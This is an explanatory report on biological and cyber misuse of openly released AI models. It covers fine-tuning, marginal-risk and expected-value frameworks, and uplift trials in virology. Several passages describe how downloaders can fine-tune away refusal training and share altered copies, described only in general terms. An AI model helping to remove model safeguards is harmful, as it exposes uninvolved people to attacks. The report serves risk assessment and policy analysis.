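# Biological and cyber misuse of openly released AI models, and when release does more harm than good

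## What is released, and who bears the cost of misuse?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Some of the most capable AI models are now released this way, and companies, universities and hobbyists build on them. People who want to break into a hospital's computers or grow a dangerous pathogen can use them too, and their victims have no say in the decision to publish. The dispute over open release is about whether, and from what level of capability, this harm outweighs the good that release does. Most of the dispute concerns biological weapons and cyberattacks.

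### Weights, and what their holder can do

A model of the kind behind a chatbot consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. The weights start out more or less random. During training, the developer's computers run the model on an enormous number of examples and adjust the weights a little at a time to bring its output closer to what the developer wants. Whatever the model has learned is stored in the final weights. Someone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power needs nothing further from the developer to use the model.

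The computing power needed to run a model varies a good deal. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertises a model with 816 billion weights that runs on high-end Apple desktop computers.

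With a closed model, the weights stay on machines the developer controls. Users type into a website or send requests from another program, and receive answers without ever holding the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes seven levels of access, ranging from models that no outsider can use to releases of weights, training data and code without any restriction on use. For misuse, the important difference between these levels is whether the weights leave the developer's control.

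People often call openly released models "open source", but this overstates how much is released. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists sixteen notable open releases, and none includes the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Licences can forbid harmful uses, but they may not prevent them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

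Apart from running the model, the most important thing a holder of weights can do is fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of new examples so that it behaves differently or handles a particular subject better. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning costs a small fraction of that because it builds on the training already done. Lawyers can fine-tune a model for drafting, and clinics can fine-tune one for taking notes. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, on their own machines and terms. With open weights, users fine-tune in private, and the process that adapts a model to a neglected language can also undo the training that made it refuse harmful requests. This can happen by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training through small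 and seemingly harmless changes, which standard tests often missed.

### The leading open-weight models in late 2026

Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index that puts their test results on one scale. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, against 368 for the best closed model on the market, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Other Chinese families are GLM from Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), DeepSeek's V4 series and Alibaba's Qwen. The best American open-weight model, with 323 points, was Ergo, which Amazon (2026) released on 1 December. It overtook Muse Spark Open, which Meta had announced less than seven weeks earlier as the most capable American one. Nvidia publishes Nemotron 3 Ultra, and the Paris company Mistral publishes Mistral Large 4. *Meta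 expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta keeps a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, closed. On Raschka's index, a closed model had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score 93 days earlier, and Ergo's 177 days earlier.

### What a developer gives up on publication

Suppose a customer of a closed model starts asking for help with breaking into a company's network. The requests pass through the developer's computers, so an automatic filter can flag them and an employee can read them. The developer can close the account. If people have found a way of wording requests that gets past the model's refusals, the developer can repair the weakness, and every customer has the repaired version from then on. And if the model proves too dangerous to offer at all, someone can switch it off. The US government had Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models withdrawn in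 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). That was possible because customers had only ever bought access to a service. (Fable has since returned to the market.)

Publication ends all of this. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, calls the loss permanent because copies spread and run on private systems that nobody can monitor.

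*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, acknowledges that users get round the safeguards of closed models too, and a banned customer can try again under another name. But this happens on a service where the developer may notice and respond. Once weights are published, the only safeguards in every copy are those built into the model, and the person running it can remove them. Mistral reports that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate it measured among open models. That figure applies to the model as shipped, and Mistral cannot know the refusal rate after a downloader retrains it. When AISI tested recent open-weight models on cyber tasks, safeguards hardly interfered.

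Developers also cannot reliably recall a model once they release it. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, where most developers post their models, can delete a file, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a real obstacle for casual misusers. It does little to stop a determined person, who needs only one surviving copy. In 2023 Mistral released a model over BitTorrent, a network where users pass files directly to one another and no single party can stop the distribution. Chinese open-weight language models alone have been downloaded more than 10 billion times, according to Xinhua. A developer that finds a flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and products built on the old version keep the flaw.

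Users also value this permanence. According to AISI, one benefit of open weights is that a provider cannot change or discontinue a model once people depend on it. A ministry that runs a downloaded model cannot lose it because of a price rise or a foreign government's order. There is no obvious way to make models recallable and keep this benefit, since a recall that worked against an attacker would also work against the ministry.

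So a developer has to find its mistakes before release. Mistral first offered Large 4 through its own service and set aside about three weeks for testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities before releasing the weights (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). Mistral could still have decided against releasing them during those weeks.

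### Costs and benefits that fall on others

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision that caused it. A householder who burns garden waste saves a trip to the dump, but the smoke gets into the neighbours' washing, and they have to wash it again without having been consulted or compensated. The fire may still be justified if the saved trip is worth more than the second wash. But the householder decides without counting the second wash, and will therefore light more fires than someone who had to pay for it.

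Publishing a model's weights benefits its developer and its users, both of whom choose to take part. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing power to meet demand. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that publishing helps a developer in that position because other firms can run the model on their own machines, which spreads it much further than Moonshot could have alone. Developers still earn money from hosting, fine-tuning and platforms built around the model, as 王 (2026) points out in *国产大模型引领全球开源生态*, a *People's Daily* article on Chinese open models. Users gain a model they can adapt and run without sending their data to anyone.

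Misuse can harm people who never downloaded the model, such as a person who catches an engineered disease or a patient whose operation is postponed because an intruder has locked the hospital's records. These victims may never learn that a model was involved, and they are unlikely to be compensated, because the attacker may stay hidden or have no money. Bengio and colleagues find it unclear who should be held responsible for the harm when someone has modified an open-weight model, and liability law offers no settled remedy. If the attacker ran the model privately, the developer also has no record of what the attacker asked, which a court would want as evidence. Misuse can also harm competing developers and their customers, since attackers may study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

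Misuse of closed models harms people too. Bengio and colleagues write that AI developers in general bear only part of the potential harm from the risks they create. Open release differs because the developer also gives up most of its means of reducing that harm later.

Releasing a model also benefits people other than its developer. Singapore's SEA-LION v4, a model for Southeast Asian languages, is built on Alibaba's Qwen, and people can use it without ever dealing with Alibaba. Researchers with access to a model's weights find faults that affect everyone who relies on it, and some of AISI's safety research requires such access. Mozilla's examples of open AI include a small model that diagnoses problems with cassava leaves for East African farmers, on a phone with no signal. A developer that considers only its own interests ignores these benefits to others as well as the harm to victims of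 misuse, so it may release a model it should have withheld, or withhold one that would have done more good than harm.

### Why biology and computer attacks

AI models can help with fraud, propaganda and much else, but governments singled out a shorter list of dangers early on. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 defined the models of concern partly by whether they might make it substantially easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or escape human control, though the last is not misuse by a person. Of the four kinds of weapon, only biological ones can multiply and spread from one victim to the next, so a small group with a modest laboratory could in principle cause losses far greater than its resources would suggest.

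Biological and cyber misuse can differ in how often they cause losses, even when the average loss is the same. With invented figures, a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an epidemic costing $1 trillion is an average loss of $1 billion a year, the same as a thousand network intrusions a year at $1 million each. Insurers and police can count the intrusions, so if a release makes them more common, the increase should appear in their records, though its cause may remain in dispute. The epidemic would leave no losses to record in almost every year, and then cause the full $1 trillion loss at once.

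Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that the world had not yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and warned against treating that as evidence of safety. The warning is justified for biology. If the yearly chance of a biological disaster were one in fifty, three years without one would still be 94% likely. If it were one in a thousand, they would be 99.7% likely. Three quiet years therefore give little evidence about which risk is the real one, although one is twenty times the other. A quiet period would be much stronger evidence about everyday cyberattacks.

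According to Bengio and colleagues, several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out, after testing, that the models could meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. In April 2026, AISI found that two closed models had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing. Those models came with monitoring and account controls, which an open-weight model of equal ability would lack.

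### How the policy debate began

Model weights became a political issue in 2023. A language model from Meta leaked online that March, and in October President Biden signed an executive order directing the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public on models with widely available weights. NTIA, part of the Commerce Department, ran the consultation, received 332 comments and reported in July 2024. It found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to that already posed by closed models and other technologies. It advised the government to gather evidence, track how quickly open models caught up with closed ones, and be ready to restrict access if the danger grew. NTIA also acknowledged that proof that a kind of model was too dangerous to publish might emerge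 only after somebody had built or published one. President Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

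## How is the expected value of a release worked out?

Nobody knows in advance what people will do with a published model, so anyone deciding whether to publish one has to weight each possible outcome by its probability. The sum of these weighted outcomes is the expected value. A one-in-ten chance of losing $50, for example, is an expected loss of $5. The expected value of a release is its expected benefit minus its expected harm, both measured against what would have happened without it. If a clinic could have bought equally good help from a closed model, the release benefits the clinic only by the money and trouble it saves. A break-in to the clinic's network that would have happened anyway doesn't count as harm from the release.

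### The formula for added harm

People who might misuse a model differ a good deal, so it makes sense to sort them into kinds and estimate the harm from each kind separately. For each kind, the added harm in a year is:

*number of actors × chance that each one tries × rise in the chance of success × loss if successful*

The total added harm is the sum over all kinds.

Published calculations take nearly the same form. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, multiply the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage it does. They do this for attackers with and without AI and compare the results. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, merge the first two factors into a yearly count of attempts and also multiply the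 result by a number for the form of release. Public paid access counts as 1, restricted access as less, and open weights can count as more because holders can copy and alter the model. Anterola and colleagues chose these multipliers without measurements to base them on. They also set the help that defenders get from the model to zero, so their figure is for gross harm. A full calculation has to include that help once, either as a benefit or as a reduction in harm.

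The four-factor formula counts only the increase in the chance of success, so it underestimates the effect of a release that also leads more people to try. Suppose that 10% of 1,000 criminals attempt a certain attack each year and 20% of attempts succeed, which makes 20 successes. After a release, 15% try and 30% succeed, which makes 45. That is 25 more successes, but the formula gives only 15 (1,000 × 15% × 10 percentage points). The other ten come from the 50 new attackers, who would have had a 20% chance with the old tools but didn't think it worth trying. This omission matters little for biological weapons, since an untrained person's chance of success without help is close to zero, but cyberattacks often succeed already, so the extra attempts may account for much of the harm.

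### Which factors can be measured?

Whether someone attempts an attack depends on what they expect to gain and lose. In *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) describe potential attackers as differing in the net benefit they expect. Easier access to a model's help raises that benefit for everyone, so some people who would not have tried now find an attack worthwhile. The same models may help the police catch attackers, which lowers the expected benefit. Chan and colleagues argue that the net effect is more attempts, but they reason from incentives and did not count attackers.

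The rise in the chance of success, which researchers call uplift, is easier to study by experiment. They can estimate it by giving one group a model and another group only the tools they would otherwise use. It's harder to work out how much this raises the chance that a whole attack succeeds, because an attack usually takes several stages. If an attack has five stages and the attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each, the overall chance is about 3%. A model that makes one of these stages certain doubles the overall chance to about 6%. But if one stage has only a 1% chance, the whole attack has at most a 1% chance, however much the model helps with the other stages. Anterola and colleagues point out that most biological tests measure the stages that depend on information, and provide much less evidence about those that depend on physical work. They add that a difficult stage protects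 people less than it seems to if there are several ways past it.

In cybersecurity, breach reports, databases of software flaws and practice networks provide some evidence on all of these quantities, though it can be rough. Anterola and colleagues, for example, start from an estimate of yearly global cyber losses that runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. But a wrong estimate will eventually conflict with the records, and someone can correct it. In biology, Anterola and colleagues find no such check on any of the factors. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that we have no observed rate of attempts or successes, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Specialists can make careful judgements, but nobody can check them against real outcomes.

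Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI on one kind of attack, let them discuss their differences, and asked again. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no fixed upper limit.

### Novices, funded groups and states

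An estimate of uplift is of little use unless we know whose chances have risen. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) compared the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found that many are vague about this. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". Magic, a smaller developer, describes one cyber attacker as a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others refer only to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors. Most major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek, have published no descriptions of attackers.

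Zhang proposes describing each potential attacker by six attributes: skill with AI, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, facilities, money and time. Each attribute has four or five levels. The scheme doesn't define classes such as novices or states, but one can build them by combining levels. In the table below, the rows on knowledge, organisation, money and facilities use Zhang's levels, and the other rows are rough inferences from them.

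| | Novice | Funded group | State programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the subject | Little or none | Trained, can work independently | Mastery |
| Organisation | One to four people | 12 to 100, with set roles | More than 100 |
| Money | Under $50,000 | $1 million to $10 million | Over $10 million |
| Facilities | Whatever the public can get | Its own, built for the purpose | Large and permanent |
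| How many exist | Many | Few | Very few |
| Uplift from a release | Largest | Middling | Smallest |
| Loss if successful | Usually smallest | Large | Largest |

Uplift tends to be greatest for people who start with little skill, because they have the most to learn from a model. Organisation, money and facilities limit how ambitious an attack can be, so the worst attacks tend to come from people who need the least help. A state with its own specialists could do terrible damage, but publishing a model may hardly change its chances of doing so. Funded groups are a harder case because neither their uplift nor their potential damage is negligible, but they are rare. Zhang cites a study of forty terrorist plots in western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. By contrast, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million in today's money on a chemical weapons programme.

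Contagious disease is an exception to this pattern because an outbreak spreads by itself, so a novice can cause as much loss as a state. This is one reason studies of biological uplift focus so much on novices. In cyber misuse, it isn't clear that novices gain the most. Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of attack and found that AI did not consistently help either low-skilled or high-skilled attackers more.

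Publication also exposes a model to every kind of actor at once. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, note that these actors can help one another. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered copy, and people without that skill can then download it. The calculation should therefore include novices, even if they can't alter a model themselves. The risk from novices is somewhat lower for the largest models, since running and altering them takes expensive hardware, and Tse and colleagues expect misuse of these models to be concentrated among actors who can afford it.

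### Two losses with the same average

The following figures are invented. Suppose 1,000 people want to cause an epidemic and each has a 1% chance of trying in a given year, which makes an average of ten attempts a year. If a release raises each attempt's chance of success by one in 10,000, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises by about 0.1 percentage points. If an epidemic would cost $10 trillion, the release adds an expected $10 billion of harm a year.

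Suppose also that 10,000 criminals each attempt 40 network intrusions a year. Because they attack repeatedly, the calculation uses the number of attempts instead of the chance that each person tries. The release raises their success rate by five percentage points, which adds 20,000 successful intrusions a year. If each costs its victim $500,000, the added harm is again $10 billion a year.

The formula treats these losses as equal, but people would experience them very differently. The intrusions cost about $10 billion every year, but firms can insure against them, and unaffected firms can help pay for a victim's losses. No insurer could compensate for the deaths and lost work caused by a $10 trillion epidemic.

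The two losses also differ in how well they can be estimated from past records. Epidemic losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, very large events make up much of the long-run total. If release added a 0.1% chance of an epidemic each year, thirty years would pass without the extra epidemic 97% of the time, and the recorded loss would then be zero. If it happened once in those thirty years, the recorded loss would average $333 billion a year, 33 times the expected loss. So no thirty-year record could give a figure close to the expected loss. It would take roughly 3,000 years without such an epidemic to be 95% confident that its yearly chance was below 0.1%.

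The 20,000 extra intrusions would be detectable within a year, because if an ordinary year had 100,000 independent intrusions, chance would change the total by only a few hundred. A developer could use such figures when deciding whether to release its next model, but to estimate the risk of epidemics it would have to rely on experiments and expert judgement.

### Comparing a release with what already exists

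All these figures depend on a baseline, meaning an estimate of what attackers could do without the release. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework for comparing open-weight models with this baseline. The analyst first names a specific threat, who would carry it out and with what resources. The analyst then establishes how much of this harm already occurs without open models and how well existing defences deal with it, before estimating the marginal risk of open models. Finally, the analyst considers what new defences people could build in response, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

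This order prevents the common mistake of treating a model's accurate answers about dangerous pathogens as proof that it raises anyone's chance of success, even when the same facts are a web search away. Kapoor and colleagues applied their steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They said this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient to show an increase in risk. The framework did not always favour openness. For the models of early 2024, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people.

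NTIA adopted the approach later that year and applied it to benefits as well. It counted a risk or benefit as marginal only if it also went beyond what already published models made possible, but warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another.

That warning matters because the baseline can move. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI with one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. With the second baseline, every release can seem harmless while the total risk keeps rising. For example, a rule might let a developer release any model that adds less than 0.05 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Ten successive models that each add 0.02 points would all pass, but together they would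 add 0.2 points, four times the limit. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem and recommends setting a tolerable total risk before measuring marginal risks against it.

Some critics would drop the comparison. The essay *marginal risk is bs* likens developers who make it to a laboratory with poor security that excuses itself by pointing to other laboratories. The criticism is fair when developers use the comparison as an excuse, but a developer deciding whether to publish still needs to know how much its own decision would change the risk, and the total risk does not show this. The total is more useful to a government, which can limit all the releases together. How far other models would replace a withheld one is a separate question of evidence and timing.

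### Objections to expected value

Several of the probabilities are guesses, so multiplying them gives an answer that looks more precise than it is. A developer that wants to publish can also choose guesses that produce a low estimate of the risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) raise both problems in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

The usual way to handle uncertain estimates is to use ranges. In the work of Murray and colleagues, experts give a range for each factor, and a computer draws a value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. This produces a spread of possible losses, with some indication of how likely each is. Publishing the ranges also lets critics see which guess they disagree with. If a release looks good at both ends of the range, or bad at both, the decision can be made despite the uncertainty.

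For rare catastrophes, though, the range of estimates may be too wide to help much with the decision. Suppose three specialists put the added yearly chance of the $10 trillion epidemic at one in 100,000, one in 1,000 and one in 100. Their expected losses are $100 million, $10 billion and $100 billion. The average is about $37 billion, and over 90% of it comes from the most worried specialist, so the result depends mostly on whether that person is right. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates should inform release decisions but not determine them. That seems about right to the extent that the inputs are guesses, but a developer that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to release, and its decision will imply some view of the odds.

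A second objection is that expected value, at least in its simplest form, doesn't account for whether a choice can be undone. Tse and colleagues observe that a developer can release a closed model later but cannot withdraw one already released. Keeping a model closed for now therefore has what economists call option value, the worth of keeping a choice available. The calculation can include this value. In another invented example, a release would bring $30 billion in benefits, with an 80% chance of doing $10 billion of harm and a 20% chance of doing $100 billion. The expected harm is $28 billion, so publishing at once has an expected value of $2 billion.

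Now suppose the developer could wait a year, at a cost of $5 billion in lost benefits, and find out which case it was in. It would publish if the harm turned out to be low, gaining $15 billion overall, and otherwise would not publish and would gain nothing. Waiting is then worth $12 billion (80% of $15 billion), six times as much as publishing now, even though publishing now looked worthwhile.

Waiting is better only if the developer learns something in the meantime. If the year brought no new information, the remaining benefit of $25 billion would fall below the expected harm, and the developer would have lost $2 billion. Delay may also lose much more of the benefit than in this example. The best open-weight model is only about three months behind the closed ones, so releasing a model after a year might bring little benefit. Some things are also hard to learn while a model is closed. Paid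 access can reveal attempts at cyber misuse, but the developer would have to run experiments on uplift during the wait to learn about the risk of epidemics.

Shorter waits are possible. Mistral allowed weeks of testing before it released the weights of Large 4. Tse and colleagues describe a similar staged release by Z.ai, which helped write their framework. Vetted security partners tested GLM-5.3 first, and Z.ai released the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete.

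Another objection is that expected value can be unfair, because it adds up gains and losses without regard to who receives them. If a release brings $11 billion to its developer and users and costs $10 billion to other people whose networks are attacked, its expected value is positive, but those people may reasonably object to bearing the loss.

One reply is to give uncompensated losses more weight. If each dollar lost by a stranger counted as two, the release would score minus $9 billion. Another is to limit the risk to any one person, however much others would benefit. Koessler and colleagues give examples of limits from other industries. British nuclear regulators consider it unacceptable for a plant to expose a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000, and American oil and gas facilities face stricter limits for places such as schools and hospitals. The right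 weight or limit can't be calculated, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to choose one.

Fairness can also favour release, because withholding a model can hurt people who had no say, such as patients who would have benefited from research that a small laboratory could not afford to do with a closed model. Anyone who gives extra weight to the victims of misuse has to decide whether to give it to these patients too. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out what is lost by not releasing a model.

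## How much do AI models help someone make a biological weapon?

To make a biological weapon, an attacker needs knowledge, laboratory skill, materials and equipment, and the desire to do it. A model can supply knowledge directly. It can help with skill only by giving advice, such as describing a technique or suggesting why an experiment failed. It can't provide materials or equipment, though it may help a buyer work out what to order. Some suppliers have their own checks. Companies that make DNA, for example, often screen orders for dangerous sequences. A model is unlikely to make anyone want to cause an epidemic, but it might convince someone who already wants to that an attempt could work.

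Researchers have run many tests of what models know and one large trial of how much models help with laboratory work. There is far less evidence about materials and intent.

### What models know about virology

The best-known measure is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of expert-written questions about laboratory methods and about why experiments with viruses go wrong. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out every true statement and no false one. Five statements allow 32 possible answers, so someone guessing would be right about 3% of the time. Virologists who could use the internet, but not AI or colleagues, scored about 22%. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, did better than 94% of them, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). (METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models.)

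Closed models have improved since then. SecureBio, a non-profit that writes many of these tests, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and reports that it outscored all the human experts on the knowledge tests. On three of the four tests, a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, outscored every model SecureBio had previously evaluated, according to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

Open-weight models also outscore human experts on tests about viruses and other pathogens. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, the American company's first open-weight model, with twelve others. On 107 text-only virology questions, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came first with 56.4%, Beam scored 52% and Kimi K3 scored 50.5%, while human experts scored 21.1%. On a similar test about pathogens that biosecurity experts consider possible weapons, all thirteen models scored between 48% and 61%. The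 typical expert scored below 31%, even on questions chosen to suit their own field.

So this kind of knowledge is already in models that anyone can download. But the tests measure how well a model answers clear questions written by specialists. A beginner may not know what to ask, may not notice a wrong answer, and still has to do the experiment.

### A trial in a real laboratory

The best evidence on that last step comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most of the team worked at Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs, the kind behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to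 use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block sensitive biology, so the trial is more informative about open-weight models than a test of an ordinary paid service would have been.

For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants spent four hours each weekday in a fully equipped laboratory. They had training in safety and in using AI, but nobody taught them any biology or told them which supplies to pick from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The five tasks were measuring out tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring genetic material. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

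The team had decided in advance to judge the trial by its primary outcome, success at all three of the middle tasks. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second, called the risk ratio, was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

The interval is roughly the range of true effects consistent with the data, so the models might have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. With nine successes in total, two more in the model group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% would succeed without models and 40.4% with them, a ratio of 2.15. That ratio is inside the interval, so the trial did not rule out the relative effect it was designed to find. They calculate that, with so few people finishing,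 a trial of this size would detect a true doubling of the odds of success only 36% of the time.

The trial rules out a tenfold improvement, which is well outside the interval. Only four of the 77 novices with a mid-2025 model succeeded. That is hard to reconcile with a true success rate above about 13%, so the 40% that the team had planned for was much too high. Forecasters also expected too many successes. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to succeed. Virologists were furthest off, expecting 30% and 40% respectively.

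The model group did slightly better on the secondary measures. In the cell culture task, which involved keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group. If models made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favour would occur about 6% of the time. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5%, and one at least that large would occur by chance 2.5% of the time. But that comparison excludes people who dropped out, and they may have differed between the groups. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

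Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing that few people had finished. They estimated that AI help multiplies success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the group with AI models than of the group without them completed the step. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the result a "snapshot" of novices' performance. These results suggest that models from that summer gave beginners modest help, which probably made little difference by the end of a long series of tasks.

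Calculating expected harm requires the absolute rise in the chance of success, not just the ratio. The trial cannot provide that figure for a real attack, because its participants had a working laboratory, free supplies and separate tasks, some of them simplified. An attacker would have to find the laboratory and supplies, and make the stages work together. But an attacker could work for more than eight weeks, and could study in the evenings, which the trial's rules forbade.

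### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

Biologists have long argued about how far the need for tacit knowledge protects the public. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people pick up through practice and find hard to put into words, such as recognising by eye that a dish of cells is unhealthy. If a lack of it is the main barrier, better text from AI models will not help beginners much. Some people took the trial's results as confirmation of this view. Others replied that the models of mid-2025 were not good enough to help much.

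In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, a research institute, published a second analysis of the data, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on the DNA task. Before starting lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and a suitable way to join them. This step can be done on a computer and requires no manual skill.

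Of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials, 27 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, according to the notebooks, and another four used the right pieces but the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded at the bench, 12 completed the task, a success rate of 41%. The original analysis implied a rate of about half that, 21%, because it counted 56 people as having requested the right materials. This made it look as though 44 people had known what to do but failed at the lab work, when many of the 56 had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones.

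The models themselves were often the problem, since Rodriguez and colleagues found that they frequently gave incorrect advice and answered vaguely worded questions poorly. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and are much less sensitive to poor wording.

This weakens the argument that hands-on skill will remain a barrier. More than half of those who attempted the DNA task failed before their manual skill mattered, and newer models provide better information. If everyone who requested materials had received good advice, and had then done as well at the bench as those 29, about 25 people would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose correctly despite bad advice may also have been more careful workers. Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the rate could be as high as 41%.

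The cell culture results also conflicted with the tacit-knowledge view. Over half of the novices managed cell culture with only the internet, though specialists had expected it to be hard for beginners because people usually learn it from a mentor. Many of the novices seem to have learned by watching videos, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

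But manual skill still mattered, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed to carry it out. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture than people who used them less, and 40% of the model group never showed a model a picture of their work. The reanalysis covers only one task and doesn't count how many people in the internet group made the same wrong choices, so it can't show how far ahead the model group would have been with better advice. Still, it makes the 2025 result poor evidence about what a beginner could do with a 2026 model.

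### Why novices did better at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested models of the same generation and had a very different result. ("Dual-use" means useful for both good and harm, and "in silico" means done by computer.) The study gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific or technical background answered written questions over two months, using models for some tasks and only the internet for others. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer task each, with or without models.

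After adjusting for differences between people and questions, Zhang and colleagues estimate that access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or about three and a half times. They describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but those figures are ratios of odds. The improvement is too large to be an accident of sampling.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI models, which is not much better than guessing, and 27.7% with them. Experts without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with models also outscored the experts on the questions about dangerous human pathogens, 41.3% to 31.0%, but scored lower than them on a test of general molecular biology, 25.3% to 32.5%. The best model working alone scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, so the novices would have scored higher by submitting its answers unchanged.

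The two studies are compatible because they measured different parts of the work. Participants in the computer study received precise technical questions that they could pass straight to a model. Those in the laboratory first had to notice that something was wrong and then describe it without a biologist's vocabulary. A wrong answer lost one mark in the computer study but could waste weeks in the laboratory, where one uncorrected mistake could prevent someone from completing the series.

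One exception in the computer study supports the same conclusion. In a long virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave all participants the published paper that contained most of what they needed. The group with models scored 53%, slightly below the 58% of the group without. Models seem to have helped mainly by finding and explaining information, so they added little once people had the right document. The result is hard to interpret, though, because part of the instructions was missing and some models refused to answer.

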